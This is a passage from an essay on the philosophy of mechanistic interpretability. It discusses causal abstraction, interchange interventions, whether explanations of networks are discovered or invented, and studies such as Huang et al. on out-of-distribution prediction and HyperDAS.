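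*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point more formally. An explanation $e$ is a simplified model that answers causal questions about a network, such as "what would the output be if we swapped this block?" Suppose that $\mu$ says how much weight each question gets, $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of allowed explanations, and $D$ measures how far an answer is from the truth. If $N$ is the network, the average error of an explanation is

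$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(\text{true answer to }q\text{ for }N,\ \text{answer that }e\text{ gives to }q\big)\Big].$$

When all the questions are interchange interventions with equal weight, and $D$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, this error is $1-\mathrm{IIA}$. The purpose of an investigation determines $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$. No choice of them is correct for every purpose, but once they are fixed, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem".

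The formula also limits a researcher's ability to get a preferred result. If someone restricts $\mathcal{E}$ to a short list of favourites, one of them will rank first, but its error may still be large. Asking fewer questions doesn't help produce a unique answer either. An explanation that answers every question in a large set correctly also does so for any smaller set drawn from it, so dropping questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations and may increase it.

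Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) explains how a high-level description can be true of a system even though someone had to find it useful first. For Dennett, a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. People's interests and tolerance for error affect which patterns they look for, but not whether a description saves space and predicts correctly. The equality circuit passes this test because three short rules replace the results of hundreds of swaps. Dennett also accepted that two quite different patterns can fit the same behaviour without any further fact making one of them the real one. On his view, none of the 159 matches is unreal just because the others exist.

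Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi take a stronger position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, researchers discover these explanations rather than invent them. The fact that several models can match one network is a problem for this view only if it implies that there is a single explanation to extract, since a network could contain several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes that anyone who believes a network has one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. High interchange intervention accuracy for one hypothesis is not enough, because a rival hypothesis can also score highly.

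The philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta takes a more sceptical view. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that scientists describe the brain in terms of computation and representation to simplify a system that is too complicated to understand in full. Such a description can be useful without revealing how the brain is organised independently of scientists' aims. The same may be true of much talk about what networks represent. But a simplification of a network can give false predictions, and researchers can find out whether it does. Interpreting the rock as a weather instrument isn't constrained in this way, because people can interpret the rock however they like.

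These replies are convincing about causal structure but less so about names. The network determines whether a block behaves like $B_1$, but no choice of causal model determines whether the block is about facial expressions or arrows.

### Behaviour on new inputs

The two circuits for the equality network agree on every binary input, so no binary input could provide evidence for one over the other. But most rival hypotheses about large networks will make different predictions in some cases, and the researcher doesn't decide how the network behaves in those cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard build on this point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

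Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that if we wanted to explain only one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more we could demand than an abstraction. But we almost always want more than that. We observe a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training, and the task often has only vague boundaries. A good explanation should therefore help with inputs that nobody has tried, which requires those inputs to produce the right values in the parts of the network that match the abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard see little hope of that if those parts are foreign to how the network works. They also conclude that representations understood purely through their causal role won't be enough to explain unobserved behaviour, and that researchers also need to know how the system learns. This weakens the case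 for the definition.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables help with unfamiliar inputs. They tried to predict whether a language model's answers to new kinds of prompt would be right. In the price task mentioned earlier, one of five, Llama 3 8B should answer "yes" exactly when

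$$[\text{price}>\text{lower bound}]\ \text{and}\ [\text{price}<\text{upper bound}].$$

The researchers took high-level models from earlier work and located their variables in the network by running DAS on familiar prompts. To judge an answer to a new prompt, they copied the variable's value from the new run into $k$ familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then measured how often the output was the one the high-level model predicts:

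$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\text{output of familiar prompt }i\text{ after the swap}=\text{predicted output}\big].$$

If the model has computed the variable on the new prompt in its usual way, the value should still work when combined with other inputs. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way and is more likely to be wrong.

They compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the price task, they changed the currency format, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. The figures below give the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

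| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Swaps of the causal variable | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prompts, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed, while the swaps lost little of theirs. The swaps did best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks, and on average they improved on earlier methods by 13.84%. They had little or no advantage on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for which the researchers had only a very incomplete high-level model.

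This supports the claim that the aligned variables belong to the network's own way of doing the task. It doesn't show whether other variables do too, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare rival high-level models of the same task. Variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but not once the IIA was close to 100%, and some parts of early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly. If two locations for the same variable have a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that predicts correctness better. One could choose between rival models in the same way when they lead to different predictions.

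Researchers still have to decide which new inputs belong to the task. Huang and colleagues assumed that currency, spelling and phrasing are irrelevant to it, and they picked changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Few people would dispute that most of these changes are irrelevant, but a change of currency can matter. Suppose the bounds are 10 and 20 dollars and the price is 15 lira. A model that compares only the numbers will place the price within the bounds, which is right if the task is to compare numbers but wrong if the task is to compare what things cost.

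The researcher's interests therefore still matter, but mainly in choosing which question to ask. A researcher can widen the task to include more inputs, but this doesn't make the network succeed on them. Two researchers who disagree about whether the model represents "a price within the bounds" may mean different things by that phrase, and they can find this out by listing the inputs they have in mind. But no finite list captures what people ordinarily mean by a price, so someone who claims without qualification that the model represents prices relies on a shared understanding of how the list continues.

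*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) has a useful comparison for this kind of dependence. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. What an investigator can discover depends on the available tools, but the filing was already magnetised before anyone tested it. Similarly, a set of experiments can narrow an explanation only to an equivalence class, a group of hypotheses that those experiments can't distinguish. "Same expression" and "same pixels" belonged to one such class as long as the test faces came from two image files.

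They also find something close to relocation in methods that claim to need no human labels. On their account, human supervision still enters through the kinds of variation a method exploits, and again when someone interprets the result. If several solutions fit the data equally well but mix the variables differently, the labels "speech" and "music" aren't stable, because a coordinate that isolates speech in one solution may blend it with music in another. If every solution that fits has the same coordinates, a label at least applies to something definite.

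They object for the same reason to a wholly practical approach, on which researchers need only check whether a method succeeds at some measurable task. Success at one task is informative about another only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed at the first and fail at the second. It is harder to say how often researchers claim more than they have shown. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports. But they had to decide what level of causal evidence verbs such as "encodes" imply, and many authors probably use these verbs by convention.

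### An automated search

If the contents came from the researcher's choices, automating those choices might show what remains. With ordinary DAS, a researcher has to choose in advance where in the text to swap activations, or try every position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this search by training a second network to choose the positions and directions from a description in English.

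Suppose the description is "the country of a city", the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris". HyperDAS takes the description and the model's activations on both texts as input. It pairs the position of the last part of "Vienna" in the base with that of "Paris" in the source, and selects a set of directions. After the swap, Llama 3 8B continues the base with "France".

The researchers tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that scores a swap on whether it changes the target attribute and leaves the entity's other attributes alone. For example, swapping a city's country shouldn't change the language people speak there. With a separate HyperDAS for each type of entity, the method averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier method, which uses positions chosen by hand.

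HyperDAS therefore automates the search for where a variable is, but people still decide which variable to look for by writing the descriptions and choosing which answers each swap should produce. The wording of the descriptions may matter very little. Training rewards HyperDAS for producing the listed answers, so an arbitrary code for each attribute could probably replace its description. The list of answers would then determine which variable the search looks for, and the system would not need to understand the word "country".

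The researchers also had to use judgement in designing the search. HyperDAS could have passed the test without locating the country, by checking whether the base text asked about the target attribute and making an effective swap only when it did. To prevent this, the researchers hid the relevant part of the base text. They also added a penalty to make HyperDAS pair single positions. The score during flexible swaps was about 94% with no penalty, a suitable penalty or too large a penalty, but the swaps were very different. With too large a penalty, HyperDAS blended the activations from every position, and this version failed completely when the researchers required one-to-one pairs.

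For cities with three-part names, the best-scoring version of HyperDAS usually read the attribute from the last part of the name in the source text but changed the second-to-last part in the base text. Sun and colleagues had expected a concept to have one location where it could be both read and changed. When they pushed HyperDAS to treat the two texts alike, the average score fell from 84.7% to 76.9%. Reading in one place and writing in another recalls the maps that produced parasite features, and Sun and colleagues warn that powerful methods may inject information into a model instead of finding it there.

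HyperDAS guarded against this by adding constraints, and someone had to decide which ones were reasonable. The version that blended everything failed the stricter test regardless of what its designers thought of it, so that decision didn't determine the results. But HyperDAS takes the list of answers as given, so neither the search nor its constraints explain why those answers are about countries.
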